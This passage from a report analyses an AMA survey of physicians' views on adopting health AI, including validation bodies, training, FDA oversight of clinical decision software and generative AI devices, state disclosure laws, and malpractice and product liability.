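| Leaders in the practice or specialty recommend it | 23% | 29% | 27% | 21% | 48% |
| Other physicians they know use it | 28% | 28% | 25% | 19% | 44% |

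Validation and privacy are nearly tied, with average ratings of about 4.5 each. Validation leads if ratings of 4 and 5 both count, but privacy leads if only 5 counts, which is why TechTarget listed privacy first.

The AMA names three more top requirements without giving percentages: a designated channel for feedback when something goes wrong, coverage under standard malpractice insurance, and smooth integration with the EHR. In the 2024 survey, the figures were 88% for the feedback channel, 83% for malpractice coverage and 84% for EHR integration, according to *Opportunities & Tensions*, a set of AMA slides (Lozovatsky, 2025).

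Only two of the 21 attributes lacked majority support, and they must be recommendations from leaders and use by peers. Physicians may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them, since few people like to think they follow the crowd. In another question, 24% chose access to experts or to practices that had succeeded with AI as one of the two most helpful resources. Physicians may therefore care more about their colleagues' experience with AI than about their endorsements.

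### Ratings without trade-offs

The ratings show little about physicians' priorities, because 19 of 21 attributes received a majority and a physician could rate all 21 "very important". The order is also unstable because the scores are close together. In 2024, the ten attributes on Lozovatsky's slide ranged only from 79% to 88%, with the feedback channel first and validation at 82%. Validation has since risen six points, more than sampling error alone would explain, but privacy has risen only one.

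A discrete choice experiment would reveal more. Researchers ask respondents to choose between hypothetical options that differ in several ways, then estimate from the choices how much each attribute matters to them. For example, a physician might choose between a tool that an outside body has tested but that needs a separate login, and one that is built into the EHR but that only its vendor has tested. *Physician Preferences for Universal Routine Depression Screening for Adolescents in Primary Care* used this method with a national sample of US physicians, and *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments that applied it to health AI.

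In a related question, the AMA asked 1,262 physicians what would be most helpful when evaluating or implementing AI tools and let them pick only two answers. Clinical evidence for the tool came first with 33%, followed by a step-by-step implementation guide with 25%. Only 11% picked a marketplace of tools vetted against industry guidelines, although such a marketplace seems close to the validation that 88% called important. The low figure suggests that demand for outside validation is weaker than 88% implies, but physicians may want someone to vet tools without wanting to shop from a list.

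### Conditions or wishes?

The survey asked what would facilitate adoption, and most respondents had already adopted some form of AI, although the AMA's report calls validation and privacy "top prerequisites" for adoption. If the 72% share of AI users also holds for those who answered this question, at least 60% of them both use AI and consider validation important.

Some of these physicians may believe that someone has already validated their tools. Others may require validation only for riskier uses. The question covered "tools using AI" in general, so it didn't distinguish a tool that translates instructions from one that suggests a diagnosis. Physicians use AI less for diagnosis than for paperwork. This may be because they are stricter when a mistake could do more harm, or simply because paperwork tools are easier to get.

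Lozovatsky's slides also cover the main barriers to implementing digital health tools in physicians' practices. High costs came first at 63%, followed by integration problems at 51%. Data privacy and security was a barrier for 37%, and insufficient evidence of effectiveness for 29%. The question was not specific to AI, but the answers suggest that many practices would turn down a well-validated tool because of its price. Most physicians probably require validation for some tools and only prefer it for the rest.

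Integration with the EHR doesn't guarantee that physicians will use a tool either, since clinicians mostly ignored the chart summaries built into Epic's record.

### What validation involves

Validating a clinical AI tool means checking whether it does what its maker claims, for a stated purpose and on patients like those it will be used for. The most widely applicable US advice on validation comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. Their *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025, advises hospitals to start validation before buying a tool, by asking the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use and how it evaluated bias. Hospitals should also ask whether the vendor will adjust or validate the tool on a sample that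 represents the place where they plan to use it.

Local testing matters because the same tool can perform very differently from one place to another. Suppose a tool catches 90% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. The share of its warnings that are correct is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)), where p is the share of patients who have sepsis. In a unit where 20% of patients have it, 69% of the warnings are correct. On a ward where 2% have it, only 16% of the warnings are correct, and staff may start to ignore them. The tool may also catch fewer cases if the hospital's patients or records differ from those the vendor used.

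Small hospitals may have too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. If a hospital tests a tool on 50 patients with sepsis and it catches 90% of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 10 patients, it is roughly 19. Pooling data from several hospitals reduces the margin of error but shows less about how well the tool works at each one.

Validation also has to continue after purchase, because patients and data change and vendors update their software. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative tools. They want hospitals to report errors to their own leaders and the vendor, and to share safety events confidentially with an independent organisation that can look for patterns across institutions. This would give physicians much of the feedback channel they asked for. But the reporting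 is voluntary, so it could reveal a new kind of error without showing how common it is.

### Who could be the "trusted entity"?

The AMA's published question doesn't specify who the trusted entity is. Respondents could have been thinking of a regulator such as the FDA, a specialty society, a university or their own hospital. The attribute also combines validation with monitoring, so it's impossible to tell from the 88% whether physicians value validation or monitoring more.

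CHAI came closest to creating a national validator. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a network of "assurance labs" that would independently test AI tools before hospitals bought them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the plan, which at one point called for about 30 labs, collapsed in early 2025. Members were still debating who would pay for the tests and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. CHAI's leader, Brian Anderson, says that clinicians turned out to want monitoring after deployment more than testing before purchase. He recalls one of the country's best-resourced hospitals spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

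CHAI then turned to "assurance resource providers", companies that offer testing or help hospitals manage their AI. One, BeeKeeper AI, set out to test heart failure algorithms on de-identified data from two medical schools, in a secure environment. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that a test could take as little as a week if all goes well. The other companies mostly offered tools for managing AI. In early 2026 CHAI began rebranding the programme and asked the companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

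Critics, including the venture capital firm a16z, objected that large companies and health systems with seats in CHAI's leadership could control which competitors reached the market. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary and the head of the FDA publicly accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and Microsoft and Amazon later left. Anderson replies that CHAI promotes transparency and is not a gatekeeper.

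A less political objection is that a developer could set an easy test, and a bad result might never reach the physicians who need it. According to CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers* (2025), the testers check a model's performance report against parameters the developer has approved, and publishing the results is optional.

The Joint Commission has a much wider reach. It said its partnership with CHAI would bring AI guidance to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). In June 2026 it launched a voluntary certification that covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring, and training and transparency. The following month, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first to earn the certification.

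The Joint Commission's AI certificate applies to the organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the programme does not validate individual tools. A certified hospital should have a process for catching a bad AI scribe, but certification does not show that the scribe it uses is good.

The requirements are also flexible. Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that they had considered prescribing who should sit on a hospital's AI committee, but dropped the idea because a small hospital's chief operating officer may also handle maintenance. This flexibility makes certification realistic for more hospitals, but two certified hospitals may check their tools with very different rigour. CHAI has published playbooks to help hospitals meet the standards, which more than 100 healthcare organisations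 helped to develop, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

URAC, an accreditation organisation, also planned to launch a healthcare AI accreditation in the third quarter of 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025). The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, announced a certification programme in the second half of that year. Both programmes let organisations show that their AI practices meet certain standards, but again this doesn't show that a particular product works. As a trade group, the Consumer Technology Association also has an interest in its members' products passing.

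The American Heart Association's planned AI Assessment Lab, with the company Dandelion Health, is closer to what physicians seem to want because it would validate the tools themselves, but it covers only predictive AI for cardiovascular and related diseases. With this lab and BeeKeeper's heart failure tests, physicians would know more about heart algorithms than about the AI scribes and research assistants they use most.

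A physician's own hospital could also be the trusted entity. Margaret Lozovatsky, the AMA executive who presented the 2024 results, favours local evaluation on data that match the hospital's patients, with feedback from several disciplines. She calls this "the model we would like to see" in *How to ease physician concerns about health AI* (Henry, 2025). The hospital knows its patients better than any national lab. But a hospital that has already paid for a tool may be reluctant to find fault with it, and many hospitals lack the money or the patients to test it properly.

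The AMA wants a role in setting the standards. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA's policy-making assembly, the House of Delegates, committed the association in June 2026 to working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on a framework for evaluating and validating AI that supports clinical decisions. At the same meeting, an AMA council acknowledged that AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes is still undetermined. *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that in October the AMA also released a governance framework for agentic AI, software that can carry out tasks with some independence. Physicians may trust the AMA more than a vendor, but it would have its own conflicts of interest because it represents the tools' users.

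### The evidence physicians look for

The AMA asked 422 physicians what evidence they look for when deciding whether and when to use an AI tool, and let them pick two answers. Half chose peer-reviewed literature, 40% chose US clinical trials showing that the tool works, and 24% chose transparency about physicians' involvement in developing it. The first two answers overlap because journals publish trials, so some physicians who chose different answers may have wanted the same evidence.

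The AMA calls peer-reviewed research the "gold standard", but half of its respondents left it out of their top two. Peer review also suits software less well than drugs, because a vendor can replace the model behind a scribe before the trial results appear, while a drug's formula stays the same. The UCLA scribe trial, for example, tested products that are now two years old. A published trial is good evidence that a type of tool can help, but someone still has to check the current version, which is one reason to want monitoring as well as validation.

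The demand for US trials makes sense when a tool depends on American billing codes or record systems. For a tool that reads images, a good foreign trial may be more informative than a weak domestic one. The Swedish breast screening trial, for instance, was far larger than any of the randomised scribe trials.

### A say in the decision

Most physicians want to be involved in adopting AI in their practice. In 2026, 55% wanted to be consulted before a decision and 30% wanted to be responsible for decisions and implementation. The total of 85% was almost the same as in 2023 (86%), but the share who wanted to be responsible fell from 36%.

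According to Lozovatsky's slides, 29% of physicians had no influence on technology decisions in their practice in 2024, up from 20% a year earlier. Another 36% said others considered their opinion but they had no direct influence, 18% shared influence equally, and 17% had most or all of it. The 2026 questionnaire also covered influence, but the AMA's report doesn't include the results.

The gap between what physicians want and what they have is narrower than it first appears. In 2024, 31% wanted responsibility for adopting AI, and 35% had at least an equal share of influence on technology decisions, though these may not be the same people. Being consulted also means roughly the same thing as having one's opinion considered. The clearest problem is that at least 12% of physicians must have wanted a say in adopting AI while having no influence on technology decisions.

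In 2024, 74% of physicians also said it was very or extremely important to be able to opt in or out of new AI tools in their practice. 43% preferred being able to opt out of tools that are on by default, and 30% preferred a one-time choice. A hospital can respect such choices fairly easily for an AI scribe, but it is harder for a tool that sets the order in which patients are seen, because everyone has to use the same order.

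The AMA's main practical answer is *Governance for Augmented Intelligence*, a toolkit for health systems that it developed with the consultancy Manatt Health and released in 2025. Justice (2025), in *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, lists its eight steps:

1. Establish executive accountability and a governance structure.
2. Form a working group to set priorities, processes and policies.
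3. Assess the organisation's existing policies.
4. Develop AI policies.
5. Define how staff propose projects and how the organisation evaluates vendors.
6. Update planning and implementation processes.
7. Set up oversight and monitoring.
8. Prepare the organisation to use AI.

Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes the minimum an AI policy should contain. The policy should list permitted uses, such as drafting research summaries, and prohibited ones, such as entering patients' health information into public AI tools. It should also cover transparency, how long the organisation keeps information, and training for everyone who uses AI. Such a policy might have prevented some of the privacy breaches in which staff used unapproved tools, if staff had known about it.

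The AMA recommends governing AI at three levels: executives, advisory councils that review the technology, and clinical specialties, where front-line staff help develop and deploy tools. Physicians would be consulted, but the toolkit can't make executives follow their advice. It also fits large organisations best, because Justice names eight senior positions that often make up the executive group, far more than a small practice could fill.

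An AMA summary of the toolkit recommends monitoring all AI tools regardless of risk. This is safer than leaving paperwork tools unmonitored, because an error in a note can mislead the next physician. But if a well-funded hospital already spends millions on a handful of models, most practices will have to monitor low-risk tools lightly, as the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest.

### Training

Of the 1,419 physicians who answered, 73% had received some training in AI, most often from their employer. Only 11% of those with training had received "a lot" from any source, or about 8% of all who answered. Some training was reported by 79% of physicians in hospitals and 55% of those in solo practice, who usually have no employer to provide it.

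Nearly all physicians (92%) want more training. The figure is in line with *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, a survey of Italian physicians in which 92.3% of 587 respondents agreed that specific AI training is needed. Agreeing to this is easy, however, and neither figure shows how many hours a busy physician would give up for it. The formats that the AMA's respondents preferred suggest that many would like it to take little extra time:

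| How physicians want to receive AI training | Share |
|---|---|
| As part of EHR training | 49% |
| While doing their job | 46% |
| Online continuing education course | 40% |
| Live environment for experimenting with tools | 39% |
| Pre-recorded modules | 37% |
| Employer's onboarding | 32% |
| In-person continuing education course | 25% |
| Formal education | 23% |
| From AI companies themselves | 14% |

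Physicians are understandably reluctant to learn from AI companies, since a company has little reason to dwell on its product's failures. But the option they prefer, EHR training, may also come from an AI vendor. Companies such as Epic sell both the EHR and AI tools within it, so the training could easily include a sales pitch.

In November 2025 the House of Delegates adopted a policy on AI education. *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* (Henry, 2025) reports that the AMA will develop model learning objectives and teaching materials, support continuing education for practising physicians, and campaign for money to train teachers. The AMA already offers a free seven-part online series on AI in healthcare. In June 2026 delegates added that training is "highly recommended" before physicians use AI in the medical record, and that it should cover the harms an AI-generated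 document can cause.

These policies guide the AMA's own work and don't require medical schools or hospitals to teach anything. The Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice suggests that training can't replace validation.

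## Which government rules physicians rank highest, and where oversight stands

Only a government can order the maker of an AI tool to report failures or take the tool off the market, though private bodies can test or certify it. The AMA asked physicians which regulatory actions "would increase trust in AI and the likelihood that you adopt AI tools", and 1,419 ranked the seven options from 1 (most important) to 7.

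| Regulatory action | Average rank | Share of pairings won |
|---|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 | 67% |
| Post-market surveillance, including reports of harm and technology audits | 3.4 | 60% |
| More oversight of AI-enabled medical devices by bodies such as the FDA | 3.6 | 57% |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 | 48% |
| More requirements for insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary | 4.4 | 43% |
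| More requirements for patients' consent to the use of AI | 4.7 | 38% |
| More requirements to disclose the use of AI to patients | 4.8 | 37% |

The last column, calculated from the average ranks, shows the average share of the other six actions that physicians placed below each action. An action with an average rank of m has 7 − m actions below it on average, so its share is (7 − m)/6.

Random ranking would give every action an average rank of 4.0 and 14% of first places. In the survey, 31% of physicians ranked liability first, more than chose any other action. The other 69% also leaned towards liability, but much less strongly than its overall rank suggests. They gave it an average rank of about 3.9, compared with the 4.5 expected from random placement in the six remaining positions.

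Each average has a sampling error of about 0.1, so consent and disclosure are effectively tied, and surveillance leads device oversight by only slightly more than chance could produce.

Physicians may still support an action they rank low, since even someone who strongly supports all seven has to put one last. Disclosure ranked last overall, but physicians still chose it over another action in 37% of pairings.

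### The comparison with 2024

Increased oversight came first in the AMA's 2024 survey, but the list that year had no liability option. Physicians may have cared as much about liability then as they do now, so the two surveys don't establish that physicians' priorities have shifted from oversight to liability. The AMA's methodology pages describe several changes to the questionnaire but don't mention the added liability option.

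The 2026 list also has three actions that amount to oversight: post-market surveillance, oversight of devices and oversight of other tools. Physicians who wanted more oversight in general therefore had to split their first-place rankings among the three. The AMA doesn't publish those shares, but the three actions have better average ranks than the three below them. If they received at least half of the first-place rankings that didn't go to liability, their combined share was at least about 35%, slightly more than liability's 31%. So physicians may want oversight as much as they did in 2024.

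### Why consent and disclosure rank last

Physicians were most pessimistic about AI's effects on privacy and on their relationship with patients, yet they ranked the two rules on patient consent and disclosure lowest. The wording of the question probably explains much of this, because physicians were asked what would make them trust and adopt AI. A consent form doesn't help a physician judge whether a tool works. A physician could believe that patients have a right to know about AI and still rank disclosure last.

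Neither rule would fix the problems that physicians fear. For example, a patient's consent to an AI scribe doesn't protect their data if hackers break into the vendor's servers. None of the seven actions concerned data security or limits on the reuse of patient data, so the ranking isn't evidence that physicians consider privacy rules unimportant. When the AMA asked about the attributes of a tool, 86% of physicians wanted assurances about data privacy.

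Physicians may also see drawbacks to disclosure. It takes time in a short visit, and Reis and colleagues found that people rated doctors lower when an advertisement mentioned AI. These would be poor reasons to keep patients uninformed, since patients may react worse if they find out later. The parent suing Dayton Children's Hospital objects in part that nobody mentioned the scribe. A clear consent rule could protect physicians from such disputes, and they want similar protection from a liability framework.

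### Laws on disclosure, consent and insurers' AI

States have already passed laws on all three of the lowest-ranked subjects. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in effect since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider reads and reviews it first. Many of the 19% of physicians who use AI to draft such messages presumably review them before sending, which would exempt those messages.

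Texas went further with Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients they use it. Unlike in California, a physician's review does not remove the duty to disclose.

Consent rules are narrower. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 requires therapists to get written consent before using AI to help with a session they record or transcribe. Older laws on recording also affect AI scribes. Some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording, so using a scribe without everyone's consent may be legal in one state and illegal in another.

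The rules on insurers mostly concern prior authorisation, in which a physician must get the insurer's approval before it will pay for a treatment. Many older Americans choose private Medicare Advantage plans in place of traditional Medicare. Federal rules require the insurers that offer these plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and a physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that insurers may use algorithms to help with these decisions, but that an algorithm's prediction cannot be the only basis for ending a patient's care.

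California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires licensed professionals to make decisions about medical necessity and lets state regulators inspect the software. Texas's Senate Bill 815 bars companies that review claims from using automated systems, even in part, to deny them.

Laws that require human review are hard to enforce, because a reviewer who approves the software's recommendation after a few seconds may comply without exercising any judgement. The number of denials that patients overturn on appeal would be a better sign than formal compliance of whether reviewers are judging cases themselves.

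Rules for insurers' AI ranked only fifth in the survey, although denials are a common complaint among physicians. The question's wording matters here too, because stricter rules for insurers would do little to make a physician adopt an AI scribe, even one who resents the insurer's software.

### What the FDA regulates

Whether software counts as a medical device, and so comes under the FDA's authority, depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Hospitals say the FDA has approved more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices, most of them in the past three years, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society article *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

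In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. Summaries by two law firms, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), go through the conditions. The software must meet all four:

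1. It does not process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as those from diagnostic tests.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It gives healthcare professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or supports such recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

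According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results, can fall outside the FDA's oversight. If the same software predicts an imminent event, it is a device. The distinction makes sense because a physician has time to check a long-term estimate but may have to act immediately on a warning.

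The polyp-marking software in the colonoscopy studies would be a device because it analyses images. A symptom checker for patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion because its advice doesn't go to a professional. A general-purpose chatbot may still go unregulated if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, even though many people use it that way.

Physicians use AI far more for research summaries and paperwork than for diagnosis, so most of this use probably falls outside the FDA's authority or near its limits. Stricter device rules would therefore miss many of the tools in daily use. Physicians still ranked oversight of devices above oversight of other tools, perhaps because devices can do more harm when they fail.

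The FDA relaxed its rules slightly on 6 January 2026, nine days before the survey began. Its 2022 guidance was stricter about software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the old guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. The agency now generally won't enforce device requirements against single-recommendation software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter, so developers make the first judgement about their own products.

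The exclusion also depends on physicians checking the software's reasoning, but the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice suggests that they often won't catch a mistake even when they can review a recommendation.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI is hard to regulate as a device because it can give different answers to the same question, and nobody can test every question a user might ask. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's web page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

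The paper suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. For example, a tool that lists possible causes of a mild rash would rank low on both, while one that changes a patient's insulin dose without asking anyone would rank high, and its maker could expect to need more evidence.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this scheme doesn't help developers work out whether a product is a device, specify how much evidence each risk level would require, or explain how the levels correspond to the three existing classes of medical device.

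The paper's ideas on testing resemble the way medical schools and hospitals assess physicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes two stages of testing before a product reaches the market. The first would be a kind of exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication and performance across different populations. The second would be closer to real practice, and could range from a limited study of past cases to running the software in a clinic in "shadow" mode, where its answers don't affect patients.

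To pass, a device might have to match the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or do as well as a median clinician. The median is a reasonable starting point, since patients can't all see the best doctor. But a device with a good average score can still make rare, serious mistakes that few clinicians would make, and a popular device would repeat them across far more patients than any one physician treats. A sensible test would also limit dangerous errors, whatever the device's average score.

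The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Physicians ranked this monitoring, known as post-market surveillance, second. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 uses. A test on 1,000 cases would contain no such mistake about 90% of the time, but a million uses would produce about 100. Only monitoring could reveal the problem, and only if someone recognised and reported the mistakes. If the FDA relaxed testing before approval and the monitoring proved weak, patients would be worse off than under the current rules.

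Monitoring is harder when a device runs on another company's model, because an update to that model can change how the device behaves. The FDA would still hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. It suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which device makers could refer to with permission. This would save device makers work, but filing wouldn't require developers to warn them before an update.

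Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. State boards license physicians, so a federal agency that examined software as if it were a physician could compete with those boards. The discussion paper leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

Any binding rules are probably far off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance took years more. In the meantime, the agency may set policy through its decisions on individual products. It did this with plans that let manufacturers make software changes agreed in advance without a new review. The first appeared in 2020, years before Congress authorised them.

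### Who wants what from the FDA

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October 2026 the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation in devices. The FDA already had something similar in mind, so the AMA seems to disagree with the agency more about details than about the overall approach.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that other provider groups asked more bluntly for the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. That argument is persuasive for testing before sale, when only the maker has full access to the product, but weaker for monitoring, because the maker may never learn what happened to a patient.

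In a statement of principles issued before the discussion paper, AdvaMed (2024), the device makers' main trade association, called the FDA's current frameworks sufficient to ensure that AI devices are safe and effective. It accepted that the agency might need to adapt its tools for generative AI, for instance by extending the advance plans for software changes. The American College of Radiology thought existing powers were insufficient and wanted the FDA to update its approval pathways, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*.

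A similar argument followed in late 2025, when the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies opposed new requirements. RAPS reports that industry groups, including AdvaMed, urged the FDA to rely on its existing rules for manufacturers' quality systems.

Both sides accept review before approval and some monitoring afterwards, but they disagree on whether rules written for software with predictable outputs can also handle generative AI. The discussion paper expresses doubt that the older ways of evaluating software are suitable. AdvaMed is right that the FDA already has considerable powers, but reports of harm work best when a failure is obvious, and a reader may never notice that a fluent, plausible summary has left out a drug allergy. The case for new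 requirements therefore seems stronger, at least for monitoring after approval.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of AI models, supports the FDA's idea of assessing risk along two dimensions and calls it a meaningful advance. It wants the FDA to refine the idea and not to regulate software that doesn't legally count as a device. Physicians who want more oversight of such software would need another regulator or a new law.

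### What the AMA has asked for since the survey

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted several policies on AI in June 2026, the most detailed of which concern insurers. The AMA opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review of coverage decisions. It wants insurers that deny care to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind the decision. Henry adds that patients and physicians should also receive the software's version history, and that auditors should check each tool at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines.

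These demands go beyond California's law, which gives regulators access to the software but doesn't entitle each patient to an explanation of its logic. An explanation would make a denial easier to challenge, for example by letting a physician point out that the software relied on an outdated guideline.

For clinical tools, delegates wanted physicians to have enough information to judge a recommendation, which may include the strength and source of the medical evidence. The policies Henry describes set no timetable for auditing these tools, although physicians in the survey ranked surveillance well above insurers' AI. The AMA may be stricter with insurers because their interests conflict with those of patients and physicians, but physicians' own software can also go out of date.

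Delegates also told the AMA to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, including AI used for diagnosis and prescribing. The laws would require such tools to fit into a physician-led team and operate at the treating physician's direction, and would require their makers to have auditable data on safety and efficacy. The subject had become pressing because Utah was piloting autonomous prescribing. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, addressed the pilot in an opinion article in *The Salt Lake Tribune*.

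The AMA's framework for agentic AI, which Gleeson reported on 16 October, extended this work. In its discussion paper, the FDA had acknowledged that agentic systems may bring distinct risks but had proposed no separate rules for them. The AMA's framework can guide hospitals and influence lawmakers, but it has no legal force. The AMA also proposed its liability framework in October.

In June delegates asked for a study of how regulators might license autonomous AI. In November the association adopted a policy, explained in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. A state could still approve autonomous software without calling it a physician, for instance by authorising it to renew a particular prescription.

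### The case against more regulation

More rules could delay tools that help patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could slow patients' access, discourage investment and help foreign competitors, though it notes that rules can be too strict or too lax. The AMA shares part of this worry and told a Senate committee that fragmented or duplicative rules could hinder adoption, according to *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* from Becker's. A delay does the most harm where patients would otherwise get no care, and the least where a physician can already do the task well.

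Compliance also costs money, which large companies and hospitals can afford more easily than small ones. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA to base monitoring on risk and avoid making it too burdensome. If every clinic had to audit its own tools, small practices might give up useful software or ignore the rule. Requiring manufacturers to do most of the monitoring would spread the cost across all their customers, although it would probably raise prices.

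A more uncomfortable objection is that some of the AMA's proposals protect physicians' work as well as patients. The June policy would require a treating physician to direct an autonomous tool even if good trials showed that it was safer than physicians at a particular task, and safety alone can't justify that. The requirement would also keep the tool from patients who have no physician, including some who turn to chatbots because care is too expensive.

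The AMA has a reasonable reply for now. A physician carries malpractice insurance, can lose their licence, and can notice a problem the patient didn't mention. Lawmakers haven't settled what would replace these protections for software. Results have also been poor when patients use chatbots without a physician, as in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

This reply depends on evidence that could change quickly, but the AMA's requirement has no exception for tools that are shown to work well. A rule that tied the amount of supervision to the results of trials and monitoring would protect patients without guaranteeing physicians a role in every task. It would also fit the risk-based approach the AMA recommends to the FDA.

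## Who is liable when AI contributes to harm

Physicians ranked clear liability frameworks above six other government actions, but the AMA didn't ask them what such a framework should contain or who should compensate an injured patient. A law could be clear whether it held physicians liable for every AI output they accept or held the software's maker liable for everything. Most respondents presumably wanted something closer to the second, though some may only have wanted predictable liability they could insure against. The AMA published its own proposals nine months after the survey, so the ranking doesn't show that physicians support them.

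In a document on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA argued that worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. But the share of physicians who named at least one use of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in 2026 while the law stayed unsettled, so liability can't be the only factor in adoption. It may deter physicians more from using AI for diagnosis, where a mistake could lead to a lawsuit and far fewer physicians use AI.

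### Malpractice and the standard of care

State law governs most medical injury claims in the United States. To win a malpractice case, a patient has to prove four things: the physician owed them a duty, the physician's care fell below the accepted standard, this failure caused an injury, and the injury led to losses. The standard of care is roughly what a reasonable physician would have done in the same circumstances. A bad outcome or a wrong answer from the software isn't enough to prove malpractice. The dispute is usually over whether a reasonable physician would have relied on the software's answer.

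Courts traditionally judged malpractice by what physicians customarily do. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law influence courts but don't bind them, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) explains that the restatement invites courts to weigh evidence-based guidelines even where common practice falls short of them. A physician could therefore one day be found negligent for not using a well-proven AI tool, even if many colleagues don't use it.

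David Simon, a law professor quoted in the article, expects AI to change the standard of care gradually, starting in certain subspecialties. The change could be unfair to small practices if courts come to expect tools that only large health systems can afford.

### Makers, hospitals and the contracts between them

A patient can also sue the maker of a tool under product liability law, usually by arguing that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate. In 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because their foam was breaking down. Patients whose physicians had recommended the machines then sued Philips over this defect in its product.

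Product liability claims are harder to bring over AI software than over a physical product such as foam. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, and product liability law may not cover either. A maker may also argue that the FDA's authorisation of its device blocks claims under state law. Medical Economics describes *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), in which a Louisiana court considered this defence for a device without AI that had reached the market by a route many AI devices also use. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a maker that adequately warns the physician generally doesn't have to warn the patient. So a vendor that lists its tool's weaknesses more thoroughly passes more of the risk to the physician, who is expected to read the list.

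A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of physicians and nurses it employs, which lawyers call vicarious liability. This is harder to establish for independent physicians who practise at the hospital. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it buys an AI tool without checking it or fails to train staff.

Contracts can shift the cost of a lawsuit through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A vendor may insist that the hospital indemnify it against patients' claims, so that if a patient wins a suit against the vendor, the hospital pays. The patient usually doesn't see this contract, and the physician may not either.

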